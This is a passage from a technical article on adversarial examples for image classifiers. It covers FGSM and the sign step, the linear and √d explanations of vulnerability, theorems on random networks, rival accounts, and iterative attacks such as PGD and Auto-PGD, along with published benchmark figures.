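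Combining twelve networks into an ensemble did not protect against an attack on the whole ensemble. When the attack used the gradient of only one network, the ensemble still misclassified 87.9% of the images.

A budget of 0.25 is large because it lets every pixel change by a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 is on a different scale. Preprocessing had given the inputs a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this budget is about a fifth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of the pixel range.

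In the paper's best-known example, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. On GoogLeNet's input scale, that step is about the size of the smallest change an 8-bit image file can store. One picture can't establish a success rate, but the change is far harder to see than the one in the MNIST tests.

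### Why take the sign?

The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest per unit of Euclidean distance, and the sign step turns away from it. For a gradient with d nonzero coordinates, the cosine of the angle between the two is

cos θ = g · sign(g) / (‖g‖₂ · ‖sign(g)‖₂) = ‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂)

The cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector equals 1 only if all the derivatives have the same magnitude, and it is close to 1/√d if one derivative is much larger than the rest. If the derivatives are many independent draws from a Gaussian with mean zero, their average magnitude is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, so the cosine is about 0.80 and the angle about 37°. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, measured cosines between 0.59 and 0.63 (angles of 51° to 54°) for four ImageNet classifiers, averaged over the steps of an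 iterated FGSM attack. The magnitudes of the derivatives in these real gradients were therefore more uneven than in the Gaussian case.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the sign step makes up for its angle to the gradient by being longer. It moves every coordinate by ε, so its Euclidean length is ε√d. A step exactly along the gradient can grow only until its largest coordinate reaches ε, which leaves most of the others far below that limit. In a Gaussian gradient with 3,072 coordinates, the largest is typically about 3.7 standard deviations from zero. To first order, the gradient step then increases the loss by only about a third as much as the sign step.

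The derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so training on FGSM examples can't account for how the perturbation would change with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained on perturbations without this problem, including the scaled gradient, but these improved the model less. They suggest that such examples may be easier for the model to classify correctly.

### The non-sign objection

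Cheng and colleagues argue that the angle between sign(g) and the gradient g makes sign-based attacks inefficient, because a step along g has a larger linear term than a step of equal Euclidean length along sign(g). Their fixed-scale method replaces sign(g) with g, rescaled to the same Euclidean length, and clips the total perturbation to the ℓ∞ budget.

For a single step of size ε, this conflicts with the proof that the sign step is optimal. Before clipping, the rescaled gradient exceeds ε in some coordinate unless all the derivatives have equal magnitude. After clipping, it is an allowed perturbation, and no allowed perturbation has a larger linear term than the sign step. With a Gaussian gradient, the clipped version reaches about 86% of the sign step's first-order increase. In the two-coordinate classifier with ε = 0.1, rescaling gives (−0.126, +0.063), which clipping changes to (−0.1,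 +0.063). The clipped step raises the loss by 0.089, compared with 0.103 for the sign step.

Over many small steps, the rescaled gradient can lead at first, because its early steps can exceed their share of the budget without reaching the overall limit. If the attacker takes ten steps of size 0.01 in the same example, the rescaled gradient has lowered the score by 0.158 after five steps and the sign by 0.150. The rescaled gradient's first coordinate hits its limit in the eighth step, and after ten steps the reductions are 0.263 for the rescaled gradient and 0.300 for the sign. If the gradient keeps its direction throughout, the sign attack ends at the best point in the budget. Any lasting advantage for the rescaled gradient must therefore come from a loss that curves, or from a goal other than raising the loss of the attacked model. The paper's toy illustration is consistent with this, since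 its loss has a peak inside the budget and the sign steps oscillate around the peak instead of settling on it.

All six attacks that Cheng and colleagues modify take many steps, so their experiments do not test FGSM. The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures with a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. In untargeted attacks on the model that supplied the gradients, the original and modified attacks both succeeded nearly 100% of the time, so the success rates were too high to show a difference.

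The difference appears when the same images are tested on another model. Iterated FGSM examples made on Inception V3 fooled Inception V4 29.4% of the time, and the fixed-scale method raised this to 41.9%. A second version, which adapts the scale to the distribution of the derivatives, reached 48.7%. Across all pairs of normally trained models, the two versions beat iterated FGSM by an average of 9.8 and 18.7 percentage points, respectively.

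The fixed-scale method's steps were slightly shorter than the sign steps on average, so its improvement can't be due to larger steps. The adaptive version's steps were about 75% longer, which may explain some of its extra gain. Clipping also limits the benefit, as the linear analysis suggests. With momentum, which accumulates gradients from earlier steps, the fixed-scale version had 15% of its coordinates clipped at the tenth step, compared with 0.8% without momentum, and its gains in transfer nearly disappeared.

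One targeted attack, which randomly resizes the picture before each gradient calculation, made the attacked models themselves output the target class on 91% to 94% of pictures when it used the sign, and on 95% to 97% when it used the fixed-scale gradient. The objection therefore has some support for hard targets over many steps and for transfer to other models, but the proof for a single step is still valid.

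### FGSM beside stronger attacks in 2026

Recent papers measure how many adversarial examples FGSM misses on CIFAR-10, mainly by comparing it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and returns to the allowed set after each one. Some papers also compare it with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four stronger attacks.

Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, attacked an undefended network with FGSM and PGD, both at ε = 0.06. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, tested a network trained on PGD examples. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) includes a network trained on FGSM with a random starting point. The table gives each network's accuracy under each attack.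 Accuracies are best compared within a row because settings differ between papers.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (Evans and colleagues) | 18.72% | 0.00% | – |
| Trained on PGD (Gonçalves and colleagues) | 56.96% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained on FGSM with a random start (*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*) | 62.00% | 47.66% | – |

On the undefended network, PGD did more damage than FGSM with a smaller change to the picture. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for pictures closer to the original, was 28.7 decibels for PGD and 24.2 for FGSM, which implies that PGD's root-mean-square change per pixel was about 40% smaller. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full ℓ∞ limit, but some of that change is in directions that don't help the attack once the gradient has changed direction.

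For the network trained on PGD, FGSM overstates robust accuracy by almost 13 points relative to AutoAttack. It can also rank two defences in the wrong order. Gonçalves and colleagues reported that adding CIFS, a module that suppresses selected channels inside the network, raised accuracy under FGSM from 56.96% to 57.34% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 43.65%.

Training on FGSM examples can open a much wider gap. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe networks whose accuracy under PGD collapses to nearly 0% during such training, while their accuracy under FGSM rises sharply and can exceed their accuracy on unaltered pictures. Papernot and colleagues recommended their library by arguing that high accuracy under its standard attacks would correspond to a robust model, and their sample benchmark report used FGSM alone. That argument fails for networks like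 these, because FGSM accuracy is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst perturbation in the budget.

Researchers still use FGSM as a fast baseline beside stronger attacks, as in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) relies on it more heavily. In that study, AI agents audit a model's security, and FGSM is the main gradient-based test because it takes about one forward and one backward pass. The models the study counts as hardened were also trained on FGSM perturbations, and a high score is least informative when the test repeats the attack used in training. The overall security score also includes other components.

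Speed matters even more in training. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) takes image models that already have some robustness, including vision transformers, and fine-tunes them for new tasks. Fine-tuning on FGSM examples was roughly four times faster than on PGD examples and lowered robust accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

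## Why tiny changes add up: input size and the linear explanation

FGSM fools very different models with one gradient and one step. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that models are vulnerable because they respond almost linearly to their inputs, and a linear function of many inputs can change a lot when every input changes a little. Before FGSM appeared, researchers had suspected the opposite, that adversarial examples came from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with too little regularisation.

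### The sum of many small changes

Take a linear score w·x with n inputs, and let m be the average absolute weight. Adding ε · sign(w) to the input changes each term wᵢxᵢ by ε|wᵢ|. None of these changes is negative, so nothing cancels, and the score rises by

Σᵢ ε|wᵢ| = εmn

The original paper gives the step as sign(w), but the result requires ε sign(w). As the number of inputs n grows, the step's ℓ∞ size stays at ε, but the change in the score grows in proportion to n.

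Suppose a linear classifier for 28 × 28 pictures has 784 weights w, each +0.05 or −0.05. It gives one picture a score of 4, and the label changes if the score becomes negative. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, subtracting ε · sign(w) from the picture lowers the score by 0.05 × 784 × ε = 39.2ε, so the label flips once ε passes 4/39.2, or about 0.102. At that ε, each pixel lowers the score by only about 0.0051.

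Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each pixel moves by +0.102 or −0.102 with equal probability, the change in the score has a standard deviation of 0.102 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.143, so the margin of 4 is 28 standard deviations away. Only one of the 2⁷⁸⁴ possible sign patterns flips the label when the budget is just above 0.102.

Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures. A linear model responds only to the part of the input that lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the picture are far stronger.

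"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" extends the argument to deep networks on the grounds that designers favour nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. ReLU and maxout units are piecewise linear. Sigmoid units are curved, but practitioners tune them to stay mostly in the middle of their range, where they are nearly linear.

### Early evidence from trained models

The success of FGSM supports this explanation, since a single gradient would be a poor guide if the gradient changed quickly nearby. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a less linear model, a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose confidence falls with distance from a set of stored centres. On MNIST, it misclassified 55.4% of pictures altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 79.3% for the shallow softmax classifier. The RBF network's average confidence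 on unaltered test pictures was 60.6%. However, RBF units generalise poorly, and the deeper networks with quadratic units that could resist the attack had high training error.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether different models choose the same wrong label. They made adversarial examples on a maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. When both the maxout network and the other model were wrong, the softmax classifier chose the maxout network's digit 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Random choices among the nine wrong digits would agree only 11% of the time. They argue that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, so similar directions fool them. They attribute the RBF network's agreement to a linear component in that network. Some digits also look alike, which would produce agreement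 without any linearity.

Training with random noise gave little protection. Under FGSM, maxout networks had an error rate of 86.2% when trained with random changes of ±ε per pixel and 90.4% when trained with uniform noise between −ε and ε, compared with 89.4% without noise. As in the 784-pixel example, random noise almost never comes close to the harmful direction, so training rarely includes perturbations in that direction.

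### Why the effect grows with √d rather than d

The formula εmn grows in proportion to the number of inputs n only if the average weight m stays the same. In practice, networks with more inputs have smaller weights. A sum of n terms with random signs typically grows as √n, so engineers divide the initial weights by √n to keep the signal at a steady size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct the original argument for this scaling and find that the effect of an ℓ∞ perturbation grows as n/√n = √n.

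The 784-weight example shows the difference. The table keeps the margin at 4 and gives the budget at which the label flips.

| Number of inputs | Weights stay at 0.05 | Weights shrink as 1.4/√d |
|---|---|---|
| 784 (28 × 28, grey) | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| 3,072 (32 × 32, colour) | 0.026 | 0.052 |
| 150,528 (224 × 224, colour) | 0.0005 | 0.0074 |

For the largest image, the corrected budget is about two grey levels out of 255, compared with about a seventh of a grey level uncorrected.

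Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √d rule for ReLU networks at He initialisation, a standard way of choosing starting weights. Each weight has mean zero and variance 2/k, where k is the number of inputs to its unit. The proof also assumes that weights in different layers are independent, that weights entering the same unit are uncorrelated, and that each ReLU is off half the time, independently of the weights. The ReLU assumption is a good approximation before training.

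The derivative of an output with respect to one pixel is, by the chain rule, a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its ReLUs are on, and zero otherwise. When the sum is squared, the cross terms between paths average to zero because any two paths differ in at least one weight and the weights are uncorrelated, which leaves only the average square of each path. Each connection into a unit with k inputs multiplies that average square by 2/k for the weight and ½ for the ReLU, or 1/k in total.

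Consider a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 100 and 50 units, and one output. Each pixel has 100 × 50 = 5,000 paths to the output, so the average squared derivative is

5,000 × (1/784 × 1/100 × 1/50) = 1/784

The sizes of the hidden layers cancel, and each derivative typically has size 1/28. This makes the ℓ2 norm of the gradient about 1 and the ℓ1 norm proportional to √784. Because the ℓ1 norm determines the first-order effect of an ℓ∞ attack, that effect grows as ε√d. The loss gradient combines the output gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities, and scales the same way.

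A random walk extends the result to other architectures. The walk starts at the output and moves backwards, picking one of the k connections into each unit with probability 1/k. The chance of ending at a given pixel equals that pixel's average squared derivative. Since the walk must end at some pixel, these values add up to 1 whatever the architecture. If the walk is equally likely to end at any of the d pixels, each has an average squared derivative of 1/d. This is exactly true for fully connected networks and nearly true for convolutional ones, where fewer paths lead to pixels near the border.

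The theorem does not cover residual networks, in which some connections add a layer's input directly to its output. Average pooling, which replaces a group of k values with their mean, also breaks the theorem's assumptions because its weights are 1/k, smaller than the usual 1/√k. The theory predicts that this makes gradients smaller. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 networks with each type of pooling and found that those with average pooling were more robust, but less so than predicted. Their gradients after training were about ten times larger than at initialisation.

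Making all the initial weights smaller is not an easy fix, because the signal in a deep network would then fade from layer to layer and training would fail.

### Gradient size and picture size after training

Training breaks the assumptions about the weights, so we need experiments to tell whether the √d rule still applies. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' first experiment, described earlier, the average gradient norm almost determined how vulnerable a CIFAR-10 network was, however they trained it. Those networks had six convolutional layers with 64 channels each.

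A test of whether the relation between vulnerability and gradient norm depended on the attack used ten networks trained with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The attacks were FGSM, a one-step ℓ2 attack, iterated attacks and DeepFool. The attack affected the height of the curve of vulnerability against gradient norm, but hardly changed its shape. The gradient norm is therefore a good indicator of vulnerability in these networks, but it may not be the only cause, because training that reduces the gradient may also reduce curvature.

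The second experiment enlarged the pictures without adding information. The researchers copied pixels to scale CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side, then trained networks with eight convolutional layers and the same number of parameters at every size. They also spaced out the inputs to each convolution so that it covered a similar part of the picture. From the smallest size to the largest, the number of inputs, d, grows 64-fold, so √d grows eightfold.

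The average ℓ1 gradient norm on test pictures grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it, while accuracy stayed the same. Training on PGD examples weakened this dependence on size and, when strong enough, removed it. Accuracy began to fall only when the dependence had nearly disappeared. A similar experiment used about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes and shrank them instead of enlarging them. It showed much the same dependence.

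On the enlarged training pictures, gradient norms fell after an initial phase of training and became independent of picture size, even without regularisation. On test pictures, the norms rose during training and scaled as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training points, a network's gradients return to roughly what they were at initialisation.

These experiments allowed only very small perturbations, and their networks were small by current standards. The first experiment allowed changes of 0.5% of the pixel range, and the second only 0.08%, or a fifth of a grey level, which an 8-bit image file cannot store. Even at that size, the attack on the 256-pixel pictures raised the loss about twice as much as the first-order term predicts, because the average gradient norm at the original pictures was only about half of that in their surroundings. The results support a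 link between gradient norm and vulnerability more strongly than they support using the linear formula to predict the loss.

### One gradient step fools random networks

Several theorems prove that networks with random Gaussian weights behave almost linearly over the distances that matter for an attack. They treat a classifier with two labels, whose output f(x) is a single number with a sign that gives the label. It is convenient to scale the input to length √d, so that its coordinates have a typical size of 1. One way to prove that a gradient step works is to show that three things are very likely:

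- The output f(x) is no larger than some constant.
- The gradient's norm is at least some constant.
- The gradient barely changes within a ball around x that is large enough to contain the step.

Suppose f(x) = 1 and the gradient has norm 1 and changes by at most 0.1 within a distance of 2. A step of length 1.2 against the gradient then lowers f by at least 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, which flips the sign of f. With 150,528 inputs, x has length 388, so the step is 0.3% of the input's length. These theorems use the ℓ2 step along the gradient, not the sign step.

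The gradient barely changes because a small perturbation hardly affects any single hidden unit. With random weights of typical size 1/√d, a perturbation of length 1 changes the input to each first-layer unit by about 1/√d. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) estimates that, for two layers and a smooth activation function, the curvature of f is about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The function therefore stays nearly linear until the perturbation approaches the length of the input.

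*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with ever smaller steps, finds adversarial examples if each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues extended this work by showing that one step of gradient descent is enough for two-layer networks, including wide ones. When these networks use ReLU, one fixed direction works for every input, up to its sign.

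*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the one-step result to deeper networks and proves that it requires a limit on depth. If the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function, and no small step changes its sign.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width. It proves only that the function is nearly linear along the gradient, which is enough for the attack to work. The gradient depends on the same random weights as the function, which complicates the proof. In a two-layer network, however, the activations at x depend on the first-layer weights only through their products with x. The remaining part of those weights is still independent and Gaussian, so one can calculate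 how the output changes along the step.

The most recent extension covers convolutional networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that adversarial examples exist for random convolutional networks, but it gave no practical way to find them and did not show that they exist at the shortest possible distance. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a single gradient step finds them at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, provided most input values are not close to zero. This distance is essentially the shortest possible, because a random linear classifier also needs a perturbation of that length.

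| Theorem | Random networks covered | Main condition on width | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer much narrower than the last | Gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, smooth activation | Less than exponential in d | One step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU | Above about d·log²d, below about exp(d^0.24) | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | Narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | One step |
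| Montanari and Wu | Two or more layers, general activations | Widths grow without limit, at any rate | One step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activation, fixed depth | Channels do not increase too much between layers | One step |

The results describe what happens as networks grow, and their constants can be enormous. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires the narrowest layer to be wider than (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ), where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max the largest width and C a constant. With one hidden layer, a largest width of 1,000 and C = 1, the narrowest layer would need more than 10²⁰⁰ units. The theorem explains why near-linearity appears, but its guarantee does not cover any network that could be built.

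### From random weights to trained ones

A random network is not a useful classifier, and training could remove the property that makes it easy to fool. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. In a small test, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to separate even from odd MNIST digits, with pictures scaled to length 28 so that ‖x‖/√d = 1. For most of 1,000 pictures, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units, which agrees with the distance the theorem predicts. But the search took many steps, so it doesn't test whether the path was straight.

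*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that, in certain settings, training a two-layer ReLU network with gradient flow produces a network that small ℓ2 perturbations can fool, even though a robust network with perfect accuracy on the training set exists. According to Montanari and Wu, the result assumes that training reaches perfect accuracy and that there are at most about √d training examples, where d is the number of inputs. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 inputs each, so the limit would be about 55 images, far fewer than the dataset contains.

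*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) identifies one way random weights survive training. It studies data that vary in only some of the possible directions. The weight gradient of a first-layer unit is a multiple of the input, as in the two-coordinate example at the start, so training leaves the part of the weights perpendicular to the data at its random starting value. This part doesn't affect the network's output on any picture in the dataset, but it contributes to the input gradient, and an attacker can use it.

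The same analysis suggests two remedies. Starting the weights with variance 1/d² instead of the usual 1/d shrinks the perpendicular gradient so much that an attack in those directions needs a perturbation about as long as the input. ℓ2 regularisation also helps, because it multiplies the unused weights by 1 − ηλ at every training step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the regularisation. With ηλ = 0.001, 5,000 steps reduce them to 0.7% of their starting size. Neither remedy affects attacks along directions in which the data vary.

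### Rival explanations

Tanay and Griffin's 2016 boundary-tilting account starts from a similar idea. A classifier can separate the data well and still be vulnerable if its decision boundary tilts in directions in which the data hardly vary, and so runs close to the data. The 784-weight classifier shows how this can happen. If we enlarge its pictures to 56 × 56 by turning each pixel into four copies, and give each copy a quarter of the old weight, each picture keeps its score. The label still flips at ε = 0.102, although there are four times as many inputs.

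Suppose we now add 0.05 to two of the four weights in each block and subtract 0.05 from the other two. A weight of 0.05, previously split into four weights of 0.0125, becomes 0.0625, 0.0625, −0.0375 and −0.0375. The four copies in each block of an unaltered picture are equal, so the changes cancel and every score stays the same. But the absolute weights in each block now sum to 0.2 instead of 0.05, and the label flips at ε = 0.026.

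This classifier is exactly linear, so boundary tilting is compatible with the linear explanation. But it challenges the idea that a large number of inputs alone is enough to make a classifier vulnerable to tiny changes. The weights must also respond to changes that do not occur in the data, or the margin must stay small as the number of inputs grows.

Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to the geometry of the data. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 28 in 784 dimensions, and a classifier cuts the sphere into equal halves with a plane through the centre. About 95% of the points then lie within 2 units of the plane. Any other equal split leaves at least as many points close to the boundary. On such data, every classifier that assigns both labels often enough has many adversarial examples, whether or not it is linear. Daniely and Schacham report that Shafahi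 and colleagues extended this kind of result to data from certain generative models.

The geometric argument and the random-network theorems both give a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, so we can decide between them by their assumptions but not by this distance. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that images are not spread evenly through pixel space, and that neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises. Daniely and Schacham add that people classify these images without being fooled, so a robust way to classify them seems to exist. Their theorem also holds for any distribution of inputs. Montanari and Wu object that even where the geometric argument applies, it shows that adversarial examples are common but doesn't explain why one gradient step finds them so easily. Both explanations can hold for the same classifier, but the results on random networks don't depend on the geometric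 one.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in 2019 that models learn features that help predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny perturbation. A linear classifier can also rely on such features. Suppose each of 784 inputs equals +0.1 for one label and −0.1 for the other, plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Any single input barely helps predict the label, but the sign of their sum is correct 99.7% of the time. An attacker who moves every input by 0.2 against the label reverses the signal, and accuracy falls to 0.3%. Equal weights are the best choice for unaltered data, so none are wasted. Montanari and Wu likewise see no conflict between fragile features and approximate linearity.

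An experiment in the same 2019 work tested whether perturbations exploit useful features or only leftover random weights. The researchers perturbed training pictures towards a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. The new network classified unaltered test pictures far better than chance. If the perturbations had exploited only leftover weights, the network could not have learned anything about the real classes from them.

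The enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures provide evidence for leftover weights. Weights that respond to differences between copied pixels can explain why vulnerability grew with picture size. Fragile features and the geometry of the data can't easily explain it, because copying pixels adds no features that could help predict the label and doesn't spread the data into new directions. Training on PGD examples removed most of this extra vulnerability with almost no loss of accuracy, as one would expect if those weights did nothing useful.

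Stronger regularisation then quickly reduced accuracy, while many of the remaining adversarial examples still had perturbations that people could not see. This is consistent with the model losing fragile but useful features, but a small network may also lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust.

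## Many small steps: what to do when the loss curves

FGSM computes the gradient once and trusts it for the whole step. An example with one input coordinate shows how this goes wrong when the loss curves. Suppose that changing the input by δ changes the loss by

2δ − 20δ²

The slope at δ = 0 is 2, so the first-order expansion predicts a change of 2δ.

| δ | Predicted change in loss | True change |
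|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.042 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 |

The loss peaks at δ = 0.05. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM jumps over the peak to δ = 0.1, where the loss is back at its starting value. Suppose an attacker instead takes steps of 0.02 and recomputes the slope, 2 − 40δ, after each step. The first three steps reach 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. At 0.06 the slope is −0.4, so the next step goes back to 0.04, and the attack then alternates between these two points. At both, the loss is 0.048 above its starting value, which is 96% of the maximum possible increase.

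With only one coordinate, an attacker could also find the peak by trying FGSM with several smaller budgets, but with more coordinates the step must change direction as well as length. Suppose the loss changes by 2a − 20a² + b, where a and b are the changes to the first and second coordinates. FGSM moves both coordinates by the same amount, so it raises the loss by 0.1 at the full budget of 0.1, and by 0.1125 at the best point on its path, a = b = 0.075. Taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one keeps a near 0.05 while b continues to 0.1, which raises the loss by almost 0.15.

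### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned this idea into an attack by repeating the FGSM step with a small step size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The attack starts from the original picture, x₀ = x. After each step, Clip returns every pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range, here 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1, so a pixel changes by one grey level per step. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. That is enough for a pixel to move the full ε, with a few steps left for changes of direction.

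They compared the attack with FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, using the classifier Inception v3 and budgets from 2 to 128. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then changed little up to ε = 32, as one would expect if longer steps kept overshooting. Beyond that, it slowly fell to almost zero at 128, where FGSM had changed the pictures so much that people couldn't recognise them either. The basic iterative method did more damage than FGSM for budgets below 48, but it stopped improving at larger ones.

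A targeted version steps toward the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability for the original picture. It caused errors on most pictures even when the allowed perturbation was fairly small.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the iterated attack as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints, and added random starting points. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative loss.) For a picture x and budget ε, it works as follows:

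1. Add a random perturbation from within the budget to x.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Take a step of size α, along the sign of the gradient for an ℓ∞ budget or along the normalised gradient for an ℓ2 budget.
4. Project the result onto the allowed set, which means moving it to the nearest allowed point.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 for the chosen number of steps.
6. Optionally, restart from line 1 and keep the most damaging result.

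The formula in the paper takes the gradient at x instead of at the current point. If followed literally, it would repeat the FGSM direction at every step, so the steps would not adjust to the curve of the loss.

Projection onto the ℓ∞ set clips each coordinate of δ separately to between −ε and ε. Projection onto the ℓ2 set leaves δ unchanged if its length is at most ε and otherwise multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂. For example, δ = (0.12, 0.05) has length 0.13. With ε = 0.1, the ℓ∞ projection gives (0.1, 0.05), and the ℓ2 projection gives (0.092, 0.038). In the ℓ∞ case, the pixel limits only narrow the range allowed for each pixel. In the ℓ2 case, scaling δ and then clipping the pixels always gives an allowed picture, but not always the nearest one.

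The step size α has to suit the number of steps. If α is too large, the attack bounces around a peak, as in the one-coordinate example. If α is too small, the attack runs out of steps before it reaches the peak. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01, so each pixel could travel at most 0.4. The allowed range runs from −0.3 to +0.3, so a pixel that starts at −0.3 can't get beyond +0.1. With 100 steps of the same size, it could cross the whole range.

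Random starts help when the loss has more than one peak. Suppose the loss changes by 0.2δ + 30δ² − 200δ³ and the budget is again 0.1. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so an attack that starts from the original input climbs to δ = 0.1, where the loss is up by 0.12. From any start below about −0.003, it climbs the other way, to δ = −0.1, where the loss is up by 0.48. A random start therefore reaches the higher point about 48% of the time, and at least one of five random starts reaches it 96% of the time.

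Steps and restarts both use compute. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on PGD examples to make it robust, and the table shows how its accuracy fell as they used more compute to attack it.

| Attack | Gradient computations per picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
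| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

With perturbations of up to ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

### Does PGD stand for all first-order attacks?

Mądry and colleagues found that PGD usually reaches similar losses from different starting points, even though a deep network's loss can have many separate peaks within the budget. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each picture, the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on PGD examples.

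The runs did not all end at the same peak. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original picture x, so they would lower the loss according to the first-order expansion at x.

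From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients of the loss will reach a much higher loss than PGD. A network that resists PGD should then resist all such first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a system only has to be safe from an attacker with a realistic amount of computing power. As further evidence, they noted that their PGD-trained networks also held up against other attacks.

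PGD gives consistent results in the experiments, but it may still miss the highest loss. If only one random start in a million leads to a higher peak, 100,000 starts will miss it about 90% of the time. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher peaks may exist and argue only that first-order methods would rarely find them. The experiments also show the clustering only for the cross-entropy loss on a few networks. An attacker using only first derivatives can differentiate another function of the scores instead.

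### Auto-PGD: letting the attack choose its step size

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified the fixed step size as a weakness of PGD. The best size differs between networks, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. They also found that the loss levels off after a few steps unless the step size is extremely small, and that such small steps don't improve the final result. The number of steps is therefore a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

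Their alternative, Auto-PGD, needs only the total number of steps, N. It starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, and at certain checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step size. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is shorter than the one before by 3% of N, down to a minimum of 6%. With N = 100, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

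- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point found so far. Large early steps explore the allowed set, and smaller later ones move toward the most promising local maximum of the loss. Each step also carries over part of the previous one, a form of momentum.

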